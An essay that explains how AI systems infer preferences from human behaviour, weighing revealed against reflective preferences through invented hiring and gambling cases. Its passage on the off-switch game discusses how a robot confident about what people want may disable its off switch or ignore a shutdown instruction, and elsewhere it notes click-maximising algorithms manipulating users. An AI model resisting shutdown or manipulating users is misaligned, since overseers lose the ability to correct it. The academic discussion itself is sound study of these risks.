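# Revealed or reflective preferences: what AI should learn from biased human behaviour

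## What revealed and reflective preferences are, and how AI learns from behaviour

A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from what a person chooses or does. A reflective preference is one that the person would hold after informed and unhurried thought. Economists have built theories of consumer demand on revealed preference, while philosophers who write about welfare have more often used reflective preference. The difference now matters in practice because many AI systems learn what people want from records of their behaviour, such as clicks, purchases, ratings and driving routes. Those records also reflect habit, impulse and prejudice.

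People disagree about what such a system should serve. One view is that it should serve the preferences people show in their behaviour, and another is that it should serve the preferences they would hold on reflection. A third view is that an AI may serve people's preferences only within moral and legal limits.

Three imaginary people show how these views differ. Ruth hires staff for a company through a recruitment site. She opens fewer CVs from members of an ethnic minority than comparable CVs from everyone else. She has not noticed this, and she would disown the pattern if a colleague showed her the figures and gave her time to think. Graham does the same job on the same site, and his clicks look exactly like Ruth's, but he would read the figures and stand by his choices because he would rather not hire from that minority. He has an antisocial preference, which is a preference that others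 be harmed, excluded or treated as lesser. Tony gambles on his phone most nights and wishes he could stop.

### The terms

People also have stated preferences, which are the ones they report when asked. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), a study of how AI agents should handle their users' attitudes to risk, sums up the case for following stated preferences as "do as I say, not as I do". It also cautions that people sometimes seem to hold unreliable beliefs about their own preferences, and that their answers to hypothetical or artificial questions may be especially inaccurate. A stated preference is therefore not always a reflective one, and Tony, for example, may only be saying that he wants to stop because his wife is in the room.

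Reflective preferences are harder to define because nobody observes them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006) quotes the philosopher Richard Arneson's definition of "ideally considered" preferences as those a person would have after deliberating thoroughly, with all the relevant information, in a calm mood and without errors of reasoning. The definition restricts how the person deliberates but not what they end up preferring. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, uses a similar notion, the preferences a person would have if rational and informed. He points out that on David Hume's account of reason, someone could have full information, reason soundly about means and still have any goal, including harming themselves or others, which is why a person like Graham is possible. Clatterbuck and colleagues also describe "deep preferences",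 meaning preferences for whatever would best satisfy a person's deep values and commitments, but set them aside because they are the hardest to elicit.

A normative constraint is a limit on what an AI may do, or on which preferences it may serve. A moral or legal standard justifies it, rather than anything the user wants. One example is a law against ethnic discrimination in hiring. Some constraints apply to actions, such as a rule that a ranking may not depend on ethnicity, while others apply to what goes into the decision. Philosophers speak of "laundering" preferences when they filter out some, such as malevolent ones, before counting the rest towards a person's welfare.

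### Samuelson's test

Until the end of the nineteenth century, most economists explained decisions by the pleasure that people expected, and they treated a preference as a difference in pleasure. Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure pleasure accurately and argued that economists should study only how people rank their options. In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson went further and proposed defining preference by choice, without reference to mental states.

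Samuelson worried that the older theory had become empty. In his Nobel lecture, *Maximum Principles in Analytical Economics* (Samuelson, 1970), he recalled that economists would claim that people maximise their satisfaction but, when pressed on what satisfaction was, could answer only that people would not have acted as they did unless doing so satisfied them most. He wanted to know what a shopper would have to do to prove the theory wrong. During an argument with one of his teachers, he realised that two shopping trips could be enough.

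Suppose a shopper buys only coffee and tea. In the first week coffee costs £2 a packet and tea £1, and she buys four packets of coffee and two of tea for £10. In the second week the prices are reversed, and she buys two packets of coffee and four of tea, again for £10. The tea-heavy basket would have cost £8 in the first week, so she could have afforded it, but she chose the coffee-heavy one. By Samuelson's reasoning, she revealed a preference for the coffee-heavy basket. But in the second week the coffee-heavy basket would also have cost £8, and she chose the tea-heavy one. If she always buys the best basket she can afford, no single ranking of the two baskets explains both choices.

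If she had bought two of coffee and six of tea in the first week, and six of coffee and two of tea in the second, her choices would not have conflicted. Each basket would have cost £14 in the other week, more than her £10, so an observer could not have inferred from either trip how she ranks the two baskets.

The first shopper breaks the weak axiom of revealed preference, which Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019) state for any number of goods in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*. A buyer who chooses basket $x$ at prices $p$ reveals a preference for $x$ over every other basket $y$ that cost no more ($p \cdot y \le p \cdot x$). The axiom requires that the same buyer never reveal a preference for $y$ over $x$ on another occasion. With two goods, this is enough to rule out circular preferences, but with more, a buyer could pass the test on every pair of baskets and still prefer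 A to B, B to C and C to A. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker added a strong axiom that rules out such circles. In 1967 Sydney Afriat dealt with the realistic case, in which a researcher has only a finite list of purchases. He showed that a slightly weaker ban on circles holds exactly when some utility function, a rule that gives each basket a score, fits every purchase on the list.

Revealed preference theory assumes that the options themselves stay the same from one occasion to the next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which they do not. A visitor to a friend's house can stay for tea or walk home, and he stays. On his next visit, the friend offers him tea or cocaine, and he leaves in a hurry. His choices violate the weak axiom, but they make sense because the offer of cocaine changed what staying for tea would mean.

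The other feature is that consistency proves little. Tony could put his spare money into betting every week, at any price and against any alternative, and never break an axiom. His choices would fit a utility function with betting at the top. Samuelson compared this to a physicist describing a falling apple as minimising a certain quantity along its path, which leads nobody to conclude that the apple deliberated. Behaviourist economists accept the parallel and say that a preference is just a pattern of choice. Mentalists reply that preferences are states of mind, that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences, and that people have preferences about things they can never choose, such as winning a lottery. Tony's choices could misrepresent his preferences only if the mentalists are right, because for behaviourists "Tony prefers to gamble" just summarises those choices.

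### How AI systems learn from behaviour

People break the axioms, so engineers rarely require perfect consistency and instead fit statistical models of choice. In each of the main methods, a specific part of the formula connects choice to preference.

**Recommenders.** A recommender system decides which video, product or CV to show next. Its learned objective, the quantity that engineers train it to predict or maximise, is commonly some form of engagement. In the simplest design the system estimates, for each item $i$, the probability that user $u$ will click on it, and then shows the item with the highest estimate:

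$$i^{*} = \arg\max_i \; P(\text{click} \mid u, i)$$

The probability itself involves no assumption about preference. A system can forecast that Tony will open a betting app at midnight, and the forecast would be just as good if he hated every minute of it. The assumption enters with the "arg max", the decision to show whatever has the highest probability. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, observe that many papers on recommendation presume that the item a user is most likely to engage with is also the one the user finds most rewarding. The click then serves as a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the thing that matters. (A company may of course rank by clicks simply because clicks pay, in which case it makes no claim about what Tony wants.)

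**Reward models.** Developers of chatbots often rely on comparisons. They show a rater two answers to the same question, record which one the rater picks, and fit a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. They then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. The usual link between scores and picks is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets it out in full. With $r_1$ and $r_2$ for the scores of the two answers, it comes to:

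$$P(\text{rater picks answer 1}) = \frac{\exp(r_1)}{\exp(r_1) + \exp(r_2)}$$

Here $\exp(r_1)$ is the constant $e$, about 2.718, raised to the power $r_1$. If the scores are equal, the formula gives each answer a 50% chance of being picked. A one-point lead raises the first answer's chance to about 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to about 95%. In training, the computer adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual picks as probable as possible. Only the differences between scores affect the result, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains, so adding ten points to every score would change nothing. The scores rank answers against one another but don't measure whether any of them is good.

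The equation assumes that choice tracks preference, because its left side describes a rater picking an answer and its right side contains only the two scores. Anything that regularly influences the rater's choice therefore ends up in the scores. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a rater who rewards a confident tone even when the answer is wrong. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists fatigue among the other influences on raters, but fatigue need not distort the scores in the same way. A tired rater who picks at random makes the differences between scores less distinct, whereas a rater who consistently favours confidence raises the scores of confident answers.

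Developers also pool the choices of many raters into a single score. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), this score depends on whom the developers sampled and how they fitted the model, so it is not a neutral "human preference". If half the raters were like Ruth on her more thoughtful days and half were like Graham, the score would not describe either group.

Such comparisons can reasonably be classified as either stated or revealed preferences. The rater is answering a question, which makes the preference a stated one, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues classify it that way. But the formula treats the answer as it would a purchase, using a hidden quantity to explain the choice between two options.

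**Inverse reinforcement learning.** Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward, such as one point for winning at chess, and finds behaviour that earns it. For many tasks, such as cleaning a table, nobody knows how to write the reward down. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, infers a reward from behaviour instead. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe to be the method's largest published application. Researchers used 110 million trips recorded in Google Maps to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Routes recommended using these estimates improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24%.

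To get from trips to preferences, one needs an account of how preferences produce trips. Perfect optimisation will not do, since a single wrong turn would refute it. Researchers usually assume instead that people choose better options exponentially more often, a model known as Boltzmann rationality after a distribution in physics:

$$P(c) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U(c)]\right)$$

The probability of a choice $c$ grows with the exponential of its expected utility $\mathbb{E}[U(c)]$, and $\beta$ sets how reliably the person picks the better option. The person chooses at random when $\beta = 0$ and always chooses the best option in the limit as $\beta$ goes to infinity. When one option is better than another by one unit of utility, a person with $\beta = 1$ picks it about 73% of the time, and a person with $\beta = 5$ picks it more than 99% of the time. With two options and $\beta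 = 1$, this is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with utility in place of the score.

The formula assumes that people can make mistakes, but that only utility makes one option likelier than another, so their errors are never biased towards a particular option. As long as $\beta$ is above zero, the option a person picks most often is therefore the one with the highest utility. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people depart from the best choice in systematic ways, as when they react to the wording of an offer or fear losses more than they value equal gains.

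Economists derived the same curve without assuming that people make mistakes. In the models that Rawat and Rust survey, people always take the option that is best for them at that moment, but the researcher cannot see some of their reasons. Under a convenient assumption about how those hidden reasons vary, the choices follow the same exponential pattern. If Tony does not gamble one night, that is a slip under the first account, while under the economists' account he had some good reason that the data do not show. Under both accounts, the nights when he does gamble count as evidence that he wants to.

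In an invented example, Ruth opens 30 of every 100 CVs from majority candidates and 15 of every 100 comparable CVs from minority candidates. If $\beta$ is 1 and skipping a CV has zero utility, the utility of opening one is the logarithm of the odds that she opens it: $\ln(30/70) \approx -0.85$ for a majority candidate and $\ln(15/85) \approx -1.73$ for a minority candidate. The model therefore assigns her a distaste for minority candidates of about 0.89 units. Graham's clicks are the same, so it assigns him the same distaste. If Tony gambles on nine evenings out of ten, the utility of gambling exceeds that of staying away by $\ln 9$, or about 2.2 units. The calculation leaves out his wish to stop. Richer data or a better model of error might change these results, but behaviour alone can never determine which goals and errors produced it.

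### What each view asks of an AI

Gabriel distinguishes six things an AI could be aligned with, from a user's literal instructions to moral values, but the disagreement over biased behaviour is mostly between the three views set out at the start. These views imply that an AI should do the following in the cases of Ruth, Graham and Tony.

| | Serve preferences shown in behaviour | Serve preferences held on reflection | Serve preferences within normative constraints |
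|---|---|---|---|
| **Ruth** | Rank CVs as her clicks predict, with minority candidates lower | Rank comparable CVs equally, as she would want | Rank comparable CVs equally, because the candidates are owed it |
| **Graham** | Rank CVs exactly as for Ruth | Keep minority candidates lower, as he would want | Rank comparable CVs equally, over his objection |
| **Tony** | Offer him more chances to gamble | Stop the offers and help him to quit | Depends on the constraint |

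Tony's last entry is open because constraints differ in whom they protect. A rule against harming other people gives an AI no reason to stop the offers if only Tony bears the losses, while a rule against exploiting addiction does. A constraint also leaves much undecided. After the AI removes ethnicity from Graham's ranking, it must still order the candidates, and the constraint doesn't determine whether it should use his past clicks or his considered judgement of what the job needs.

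## The case for learning from what people do

If an AI did not learn from behaviour, it would have to ask people what they want, or its designers would have to decide for them. Defenders of revealed preference argue that people are bad at explaining what they want and that designers have no right to decide it for them.

### Why choices may be better evidence than words

Choices use up money or time, so people have less reason to fake them than to misstate what they care about. A shopper can say that she cares about animal welfare without giving anything up, but she pays more if she buys the free-range eggs. Tony loses nothing by telling his wife that he wants to stop gambling, but he would lose his evening's entertainment if he deleted the app. The argument is weaker for much of the behaviour that AI systems record. A click takes about a second, and opening a CV takes Ruth little longer,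 so her clicks are weak evidence of what she would give up to hire the people she prefers.

People also want things that they can't put into words. In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, compares this to hearing the difference between "cat" and "cut", which people can do without being able to write down the rule. The robotics researcher Dorsa Sadigh told Quanta Magazine that most people, if asked what they want from a self-driving car, would say it should avoid collisions. But very safe cars drive too slowly and brake so often that passengers feel sick, and Sadigh has sat behind one that had stopped for something like a plastic bag. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, imagine a traveller who tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. It buys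 a non-refundable ticket with an extremely long layover, which she never thought to rule out. The agent might have avoided this mistake by learning from her past bookings.

### Choices against written instructions

Ellis and Huang, economists at Monash University, tested whether choices communicate more than words. In early 2026 they recruited American adults online and analysed the results of 267 of them. Each participant first chose between two lotteries 13 times. Some of these choices were easy, because one lottery was plainly better, and others were close. The participants then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose lotteries for them. They could look at their earlier choices while they wrote, and they had to spend at least a minute on the task. Afterwards they made 13 new choices between similar lotteries. Their bonus came from a single lottery, drawn at random from those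 that they or their agents had chosen, so they had reason to take both the choices and the instructions seriously.

For each participant, the researchers set up two agents with Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic. One agent saw the participant's 13 earlier choices, the other saw the written instructions, and each predicted the new choices. The agent with the choices was right 74% of the time and the agent with the instructions 71%, compared with 65% for an agent that knew nothing about the participant. Two past choices were enough to match the instructions, unless they came from the easy questions, in which case the agent was right 68% of the time.

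Results varied considerably between participants. Past choices worked better for 46% of them, instructions worked better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Ellis and Huang also asked participants to pick one of the two agents to act for them. Excluding ties, 56% picked the more accurate one, which is statistically no better than guessing. The main results were similar when they replaced Claude with OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

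Choices had the biggest advantage among participants who showed patterns that the French economist Maurice Allais made famous in 1953. The table gives the probabilities from one of the tests, but the prizes are invented.

| | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| **First choice** | $30 for certain | 80% chance of $40 |
| **Second choice** | 25% chance of $30 | 20% chance of $40 |

Some people take the certain $30 in the first choice and the 20% chance of $40 in the second. This violates expected utility theory, the standard economic account of rational choice under risk. If $u$ is the utility of a prize and winning nothing has a utility of zero, taking the certain $30 implies that $u(30) > 0.8\,u(40)$. Dividing both sides by four gives $0.25\,u(30) > 0.2\,u(40)$, so the same person should take the 25% chance of $30 in the second choice. Economists call this reversal the common ratio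 effect, because the second choice divides both chances of winning by the same number.

The common consequence effect is closely related. Here the first choice is between $30 for certain and a lottery with a 20% chance of $40, a 75% chance of $30 and a 5% chance of nothing. Both options include a 75% chance of $30, and replacing it with a 75% chance of nothing produces the choice in the second row of the table. According to expected utility theory, changing a part that both options share should not affect which one people choose, but it often does.

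Ellis and Huang tested for each effect twice and also counted the reverse patterns, so a participant could show from zero to four patterns. Among the quarter who showed none, the two agents did about equally well. With each additional pattern, accuracy was 4.1 points lower for the agent with instructions and 2.6 points lower for the agent with choices. The researchers suggest that participants who show more patterns may have more complicated preferences, which are harder to describe but still show in their choices. Someone who follows expected utility theory only has to explain how much she values each sum of money, whereas others must also explain how they treat probabilities.

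The experiment is good evidence that an AI can learn more from a few choices than from a short written instruction, but much weaker evidence about prejudice. Few people are ashamed of how they choose between lotteries, and those choices affect nobody else. But Graham might well leave his prejudice out of any instructions he wrote. His clicks would then predict his hiring far better than his instructions would, but that wouldn't settle whether an AI ought to act on those clicks.

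Another problem is that the researchers counted an agent as right when it predicted what the participant went on to choose. This made revealed preference both one of the methods being compared and the standard for judging them. Suppose Ruth wrote, "Ignore ethnicity and rank people by experience." An agent that obeyed her would predict her next clicks less accurately than one that had learned from her old clicks, so it would score lower for doing what she would want on reflection. Similarly, if the participants who showed Allais patterns would correct those patterns on reflection, an agent that ignored the patterns would serve them better but score worse. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that a person's true preferences may be unclear when stated and revealed preferences diverge, for instance because the person is impulsive or wants to look good.

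Some evidence suggests that the participants' main difficulty was in writing their instructions. Claude wrote instructions based on each participant's 13 choices, and an agent that followed these was right 73% of the time, not statistically different from the rate for the agent that saw the choices themselves. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters and the participants' own averaged 239. But Claude had worked from the choices, so its instructions described revealed preferences. The result shows that words can carry the information in a person's choices, but not that the person would agree with the description.

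### Sugden and the opportunity to choose

Another argument for respecting people's choices holds even if those choices aren't good evidence of anything. Economists have traditionally judged an arrangement by how well it satisfies people's preferences, which makes sense only if those preferences are stable. But behavioural research has found that choices often shift with the context. In *The Opportunity Criterion*, the British economist Robert Sugden (2004) responds by starting from the idea that opportunity and responsibility have moral value, whether or not people's preferences are coherent. His approach is the opposite of having a planner work out what people would choose if they were more consistent and give them that.

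*Characterising competitive equilibrium in terms of opportunity* (Sugden, 2016) sets out the criterion for an economy in which people trade goods they already own. Trading rules must meet two conditions. First, the trades that people choose must be possible together. For example, nobody can buy apples that no one is selling. Second, whenever the rules exclude another possible combination of trades, at least one person involved must already be able to get the same goods and more money than that combination would give them.

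For example, suppose Anna has a sack of apples and Ben has some cash. Rules that ban all sales fail the test, because Anna might want to sell the sack for £6 and Ben might want to buy it at that price, and neither has a better version of that deal available. Now suppose anyone may buy or sell at £6 a sack, and Anna wants to sell and Ben wants to buy. These rules pass, because although they exclude sales at £5 and £7, Anna can already get more than £5 and Ben can already pay less than £7.

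The criterion does not mention preferences, except to assume that everyone likes having more money. Anna could sell her apples on Monday and refuse an identical offer on Tuesday, and the market would still meet the criterion. Sugden and McQuillin showed that every competitive equilibrium meets it, even if people's choices break the weak axiom of revealed preference. Sugden's 2016 paper adds a stronger version, which applies the same test to every smaller group of traders as well as to everyone together.

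Sugden's argument can be made against AI designers who want to correct people's choices. If engineers decide that Tony's gambling does not reflect what he wants, they need some other basis for deciding what he wants, and they may well use their own values. Russell sees this danger even with evil behaviour. In the essay that compares preferences to speech sounds, he asks whether developers could avoid corrupting robots without imposing "preemptive (and hence culturally relative) constraints" on people's values.

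But the case for letting people choose does not by itself justify learning from their choices. It supports leaving the betting app on Tony's phone, but not sending him an offer at midnight because he is likely to open it. A recommender that shows him little except gambling may also make his other options harder to find. Designers who claim merely to defer to users still decide which behaviour to record and what to put on the screen. Russell argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that algorithms built to maximise clicks will learn to manipulate people into clicking more predictably. If he is right, these algorithms partly create the choices they learn from.

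In *Opportunity, not Welfare*, Van Emmerick and Dold argue that legal scholars should adopt a standard like Sugden's, because people's preferences may change from one legal arrangement to another. *Taking psychology seriously*, a response to Sugden's 2018 book, calls his proposal a step in the right direction but argues that it draws too little on psychology.

The criterion does little to help the people Graham turns away. Sugden says that, like economists' usual standard of efficiency, it does not address distribution. Graham and a minority candidate are free to agree on a job, and they fail to do so only because Graham does not want to.

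### Russell's version: behaviour as evidence

Russell wants AI to learn from behaviour, but he does not define preference by choice as Samuelson did. In his 2017 talk *3 principles for creating safer AI*, he explained that by human values he meant whatever people would prefer their lives to be like. He proposes that a machine's only aim should be to satisfy human preferences, that it should start out uncertain what they are, and that human behaviour should be its ultimate source of information about them. In *If We Succeed* (2022), he counts requests, commands and even inaction as behaviour. A stated preference is therefore evidence too, and such an AI could take account of Tony's wish to stop gambling as well as the nights when he gambles.

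*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, turned this idea into a mathematical model now known as an assistance game. The game has two players, a human and a robot. At the start, the human knows her own reward function, which gives a value to every outcome, while the robot has only a range of possible reward functions and a probability for each. At every step, both players see the state of the world, act, and see what the other did. Both then receive the same reward, set by the human's reward function, and the robot uses her action to revise its probabilities.

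Because the players share a reward, the human has a reason to teach. In an example from the paper, a person makes two items, in any mixture of paperclips and staples. A robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48, and the robot starts with no idea which she prefers. If she were working alone, she would make two paperclips, for a reward of 1.04. If she did the same here, and the robot assumed she was acting as she would alone, it would infer that she probably likes paperclips much more than staples. It would make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.04 on her own work, but the robot infers that she values the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

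An assistance game therefore treats what people do as partly communication, and a robot that takes their actions literally can misinterpret them. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) presents a much faster way to solve such games, without having to assume that the human is rational. In the larger games that this method made solvable, the human still taught and the robot still interpreted her actions as teaching.

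A robot that is uncertain about what people want also has a reason to let them overrule it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that can carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let the human decide. In the Quanta Magazine article's version of the game, a robot called Robbie must decide whether to book an expensive hotel room for Harriet. Robbie estimates that the booking's value to her is between −40 and +60, with an average of +10, and that doing nothing is worth 0. If all values in that range are equally likely and Harriet judges correctly, she will accept 60% of the time, and the bookings she accepts will be worth +30 on average. Asking her is therefore worth +18 on average, compared with +10 for booking without asking.

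This result depends on how well Harriet chooses. If she gave the wrong answer 40% of the time, regardless of the stakes, asking her would be worth only +7.6, and Robbie would do better to book the room without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off. They proved that a robot that is certain what the human wants will defer to her only if she is perfectly rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds, in a model where the human communicates her preferences to the robot, that if she is imperfectly rational, the robot must be uncertain or it will disable the switch.

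So Russell's approach does not rule out paternalism. A machine that was confident about what Tony wanted, and that his gambling was a mistake, would have a reason to stop him, even if it was wrong. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who reviewed Russell's book *Human Compatible* and the papers behind it, agrees with a critic, Ryan Carey, that a machine with mistaken beliefs about what people want may ignore an instruction to shut down. Making the machine less certain could reduce this risk, but a very uncertain machine is much less able to help.

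### Learning from prejudiced people without copying them

Russell argues that a machine can learn what people want without coming to want it too, so his proposal need not lead machines to pick up people's vices. A household robot can learn from its owner's mornings that she likes coffee, but nobody intends the robot to want coffee for itself. In his 2017 talk, Russell gave the example of a passport official who takes bribes because he needs to feed his family and pay for his children's education. A robot that understood his reasons would help him send his children to school rather than start stealing.

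This reply works well for Ruth, provided that the machine correctly infers why she behaves as she does. If she wants the best recruits and passes over minority candidates out of habit, an AI that inferred this would rank comparable CVs equally. But to infer it, the AI would need a good account of her mistakes. Under the Boltzmann formula, her clicks implied a distaste for minority candidates, and an assistance game that used the formula would reach the same result. Russell agrees that machines will need realistic models of how people think, because a machine that assumed perfect play would conclude that a losing chess player had wanted to lose. Shah expects such a model to be extremely hard to get completely right. He thinks people could plausibly correct its errors as they appeared, but he isn't sure that this would be enough.

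Graham is a harder case. The official takes bribes to get something decent, and a robot can help him get it another way. Graham simply does not want to hire people from the minority. A machine that learned his preferences perfectly and served only him would rank minority applicants lower.

Russell's main answer is that the machine should serve everyone, not just its user. The candidates want a fair hearing, and their preferences count too. Whether that protects them depends on how the machine weighs a lost job against Graham's dislike, and on how many people share that dislike. In his 2022 essay, Russell lists the preferences of "evil individuals" among the unsolved problems. Not every company would build its AI to serve everyone, either. According to Shah's summary of *Human Compatible*, giving each person a separate AI agent could favour people who care less about others, because their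 agents could consider plans that a more considerate person's agent would reject. If Harriet were running late for a meeting with Ivan, for instance, her agent might arrange for Ivan to be even later. Shah is more hopeful than Russell that people could still restrain one another by penalising those who break social norms, at least if everybody had such an agent.

Russell has also suggested excluding or discounting some preferences. He told Quanta Magazine that his gut feeling was that programmers could successfully give harmful preferences less weight. But they would need a standard of harm, which they could not get from Graham's behaviour and would have to impose on him. In an earlier essay, Russell suggests taking one from a version of Kant's categorical imperative, which judges a principle by what would happen if everyone followed it. If everyone gave little or no value to other people's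 well-being, Russell argues, nobody would obtain much of what they wanted. The test works against general selfishness but is less effective against prejudice aimed at a small group. If Graham belongs to the majority, he would lose very little in a world where everyone shared his dislike of the minority.

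## The case for following what people would want on reflection

Russell treats behaviour as evidence of what people want. Defenders of reflective preference agree, but add that a machine should follow people's considered wishes when their behaviour conflicts with them. Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) illustrates the idea with Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He wrongly guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box. Someone who knows the diamond is in box B would not help Fred by giving him box A, since he asked for it only because he thought it held the diamond.

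Fred lacks only one fact he needs to choose correctly, so almost everyone will agree about his case. Ruth needs some figures and an afternoon to think, and Tony needs more self-control than he has. Theories of reflective preference differ in how far they depart from the real person making the choice. The most cautious theories exclude only choices that people make because of a misunderstanding, while the most ambitious are attempts to work out what all of humanity would want if it were wiser.

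### Discarding mistaken choices

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, the economists Bernheim and Rangel (2008) stay close to Samuelson by judging what is good for people from their choices, without a theory of their hidden aims. Because people's choices often conflict, Bernheim and Rangel rank option $x$ above option $y$, written $x\,P^{*}\,y$, only if the person never chooses $y$ when $x$ is available. For someone whose choices are consistent, this rule gives the same ranking as ordinary revealed preference.

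Bernheim and Rangel's rule leaves two options unranked when a person chooses inconsistently between them. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes an experiment in which workers chose free snacks for delivery a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier, were more likely to pick something unhealthy than those who chose after lunch, even for delivery at the same hour. If a worker wanted an apple when choosing after lunch but a Mars bar when choosing at five o'clock, the rule would not rank the two.

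Showing that a particular choice was unreliable can close some of these gaps. Bernheim and Rangel would discard a choice if the person misunderstood the options, perhaps because she overlooked one, forgot a relevant fact or misjudged the consequences. They call such a choice a mistake if the same person's more reliable choices contradict it. Their example is an American visitor to Britain who looks only to the left before stepping into the road, despite knowing that the traffic comes from the right. One should infer what he wants from how he crosses when he is paying attention to the traffic, rather than conclude from this choice that he wants to be hit.

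Evidence that a choice was unreliable has to come from something other than the choice itself. A short test might show that the person didn't know a crucial fact, or she might say that she had missed something. For addiction, Bernheim and Rangel use evidence from neuroscience. They argue that repeated use of a drug disrupts the brain's forecasts of reward when the user meets cues associated with it, such as the place where he usually takes it. They would therefore ignore what he chooses near those cues and rely on what he chooses elsewhere, including any commitments he makes in advance. If gambling works the same way, a recommender could ignore the bets Tony placed after a midnight notification and give weight to the deposit limit he set on Sunday morning.

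An engineer could apply this rule without imagining an ideal Tony, by deleting some records from the training data and relying on his remaining choices. But she would need evidence that the midnight bets were unreliable, and Tony's own choices cannot provide it. Suppose he declares on Sunday that his Sunday decisions should overrule his midnight ones. Bernheim and Rangel point out that this is one more choice made away from temptation, so it cannot show that such choices are better. Some people think a calm chooser judges more clearly, while others think she has forgotten how good the reward feels.

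How the rule applies to Ruth depends on why she skips the CVs. If she skims past the qualifications of minority candidates, she has misperceived her options, and an AI could disregard those clicks and learn from the choices she makes when she reads carefully. If she takes in every qualification and is still less keen on those candidates, her clicks still count under the rule as evidence of what she wants.

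### What a fully informed person would want

Under other theories, Ruth should be corrected in either case, because what matters is what she would want if she knew enough and thought clearly. The economist John Harsanyi distinguished people's "manifest" preferences, which appear in their behaviour, from their "true" ones, which are the same as reflective preferences. Sobel (1994) rejects such theories in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, but says they are appealing because people's actual preferences can rest on false beliefs, and satisfying those preferences may leave people no better off.

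In 1979, the philosopher Richard Brandt described how a real person might get closer to this ideal. She would bring the relevant information to mind repeatedly and vividly, and see which desires survived. Tony could picture his bank statement every time he reached for his phone. If the urge to bet faded for good, it would fail Brandt's test.

A perfectly informed self may also want things that are of no use to the actual person. If he knew all of mathematics, he might want to work on a problem that the actual person couldn't understand. Peter Railton, another American philosopher, therefore treated the informed self as an adviser and asked what he would want the actual self to want, given the actual self's circumstances. A fully informed Tony might feel no pull towards gambling and so have no need to block betting sites, but he could still advise the real Tony to block them.

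The philosopher Connie Rosati doubted that people have reason to listen to such an adviser. Norlin (1995), reviewing her article, gives the example of a man who freely points out his friends' faults. To grasp how much this hurts them, his adviser must have the empathy he lacks, and he may not care what an empathetic version of himself would want. Norlin compares him to someone who hates chocolate and has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed self would like him to. Beaulieu (1997) replies that a person's ideals are part of what motivates him. If the blunt man wishes he were kinder, he already has a reason to take the advice, but this reply doesn't apply to a man who has no such wish.

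Rosati also questioned whether the adviser could exist. Appreciating a life of close attention to other people takes a different kind of character from appreciating a life of cheerful insensitivity. An adviser who could fully appreciate both might have no settled character from which to prefer either. Sobel's argument is similar, and Gwern, in *Against utilitarianism*, breaks it into steps. If the adviser only reads about the possible lives, she may miss what only experience could teach her. If she lives them one after another, the earlier lives will affect how she experiences the later ones. After twenty years in cities, for example, she can no longer discover what it is like to have known only one village. If she forgets each life before starting the next, she will end up with separate verdicts that may conflict.

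These objections are much weaker against a less demanding theory. Norlin observes that Rosati's arguments apply only if the adviser must know everything about the options, and that Rosati might accept a theory in which the person knows as much as she can. Gwern argues that Sobel needs a judge who never makes an error, a standard that no ethical system could meet. If some well-informed versions of a person would choose one life and some another, neither life may be better for her. Most decisions that people hand to an AI are also smaller than a choice between whole lives. To rank CVs as Ruth would want on reflection, a system doesn't need to know which of two lives she would prefer.

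### Whether there is a preference to recover

Infante and colleagues (among them Robert Sugden, who defends opportunity) raise an objection that also applies to small decisions. They argue that economists who try to "purify" preferences assume there is a rational agent inside each person, and they see no reason to believe that this agent exists. In the economists' picture, the agent knows what it wants but is trapped in a psychological shell that distorts its choices through inattention, temptation and so on, so removing the distortions would leave the agent's preferences.

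They describe an ordinary man, Joe, who chooses between cake and fruit in a cafeteria and takes whichever is nearer the front of the counter. Then they imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but perfect information, attention, reasoning and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would give him and how much good the fruit would do him. He may still find no reason to weigh them one way rather than another. If so, he makes no error by following his inclination to take whatever is at the front. A cafeteria manager who wanted to arrange the counter to suit Joe's real preference could not do so, because Joe would have no such preference.

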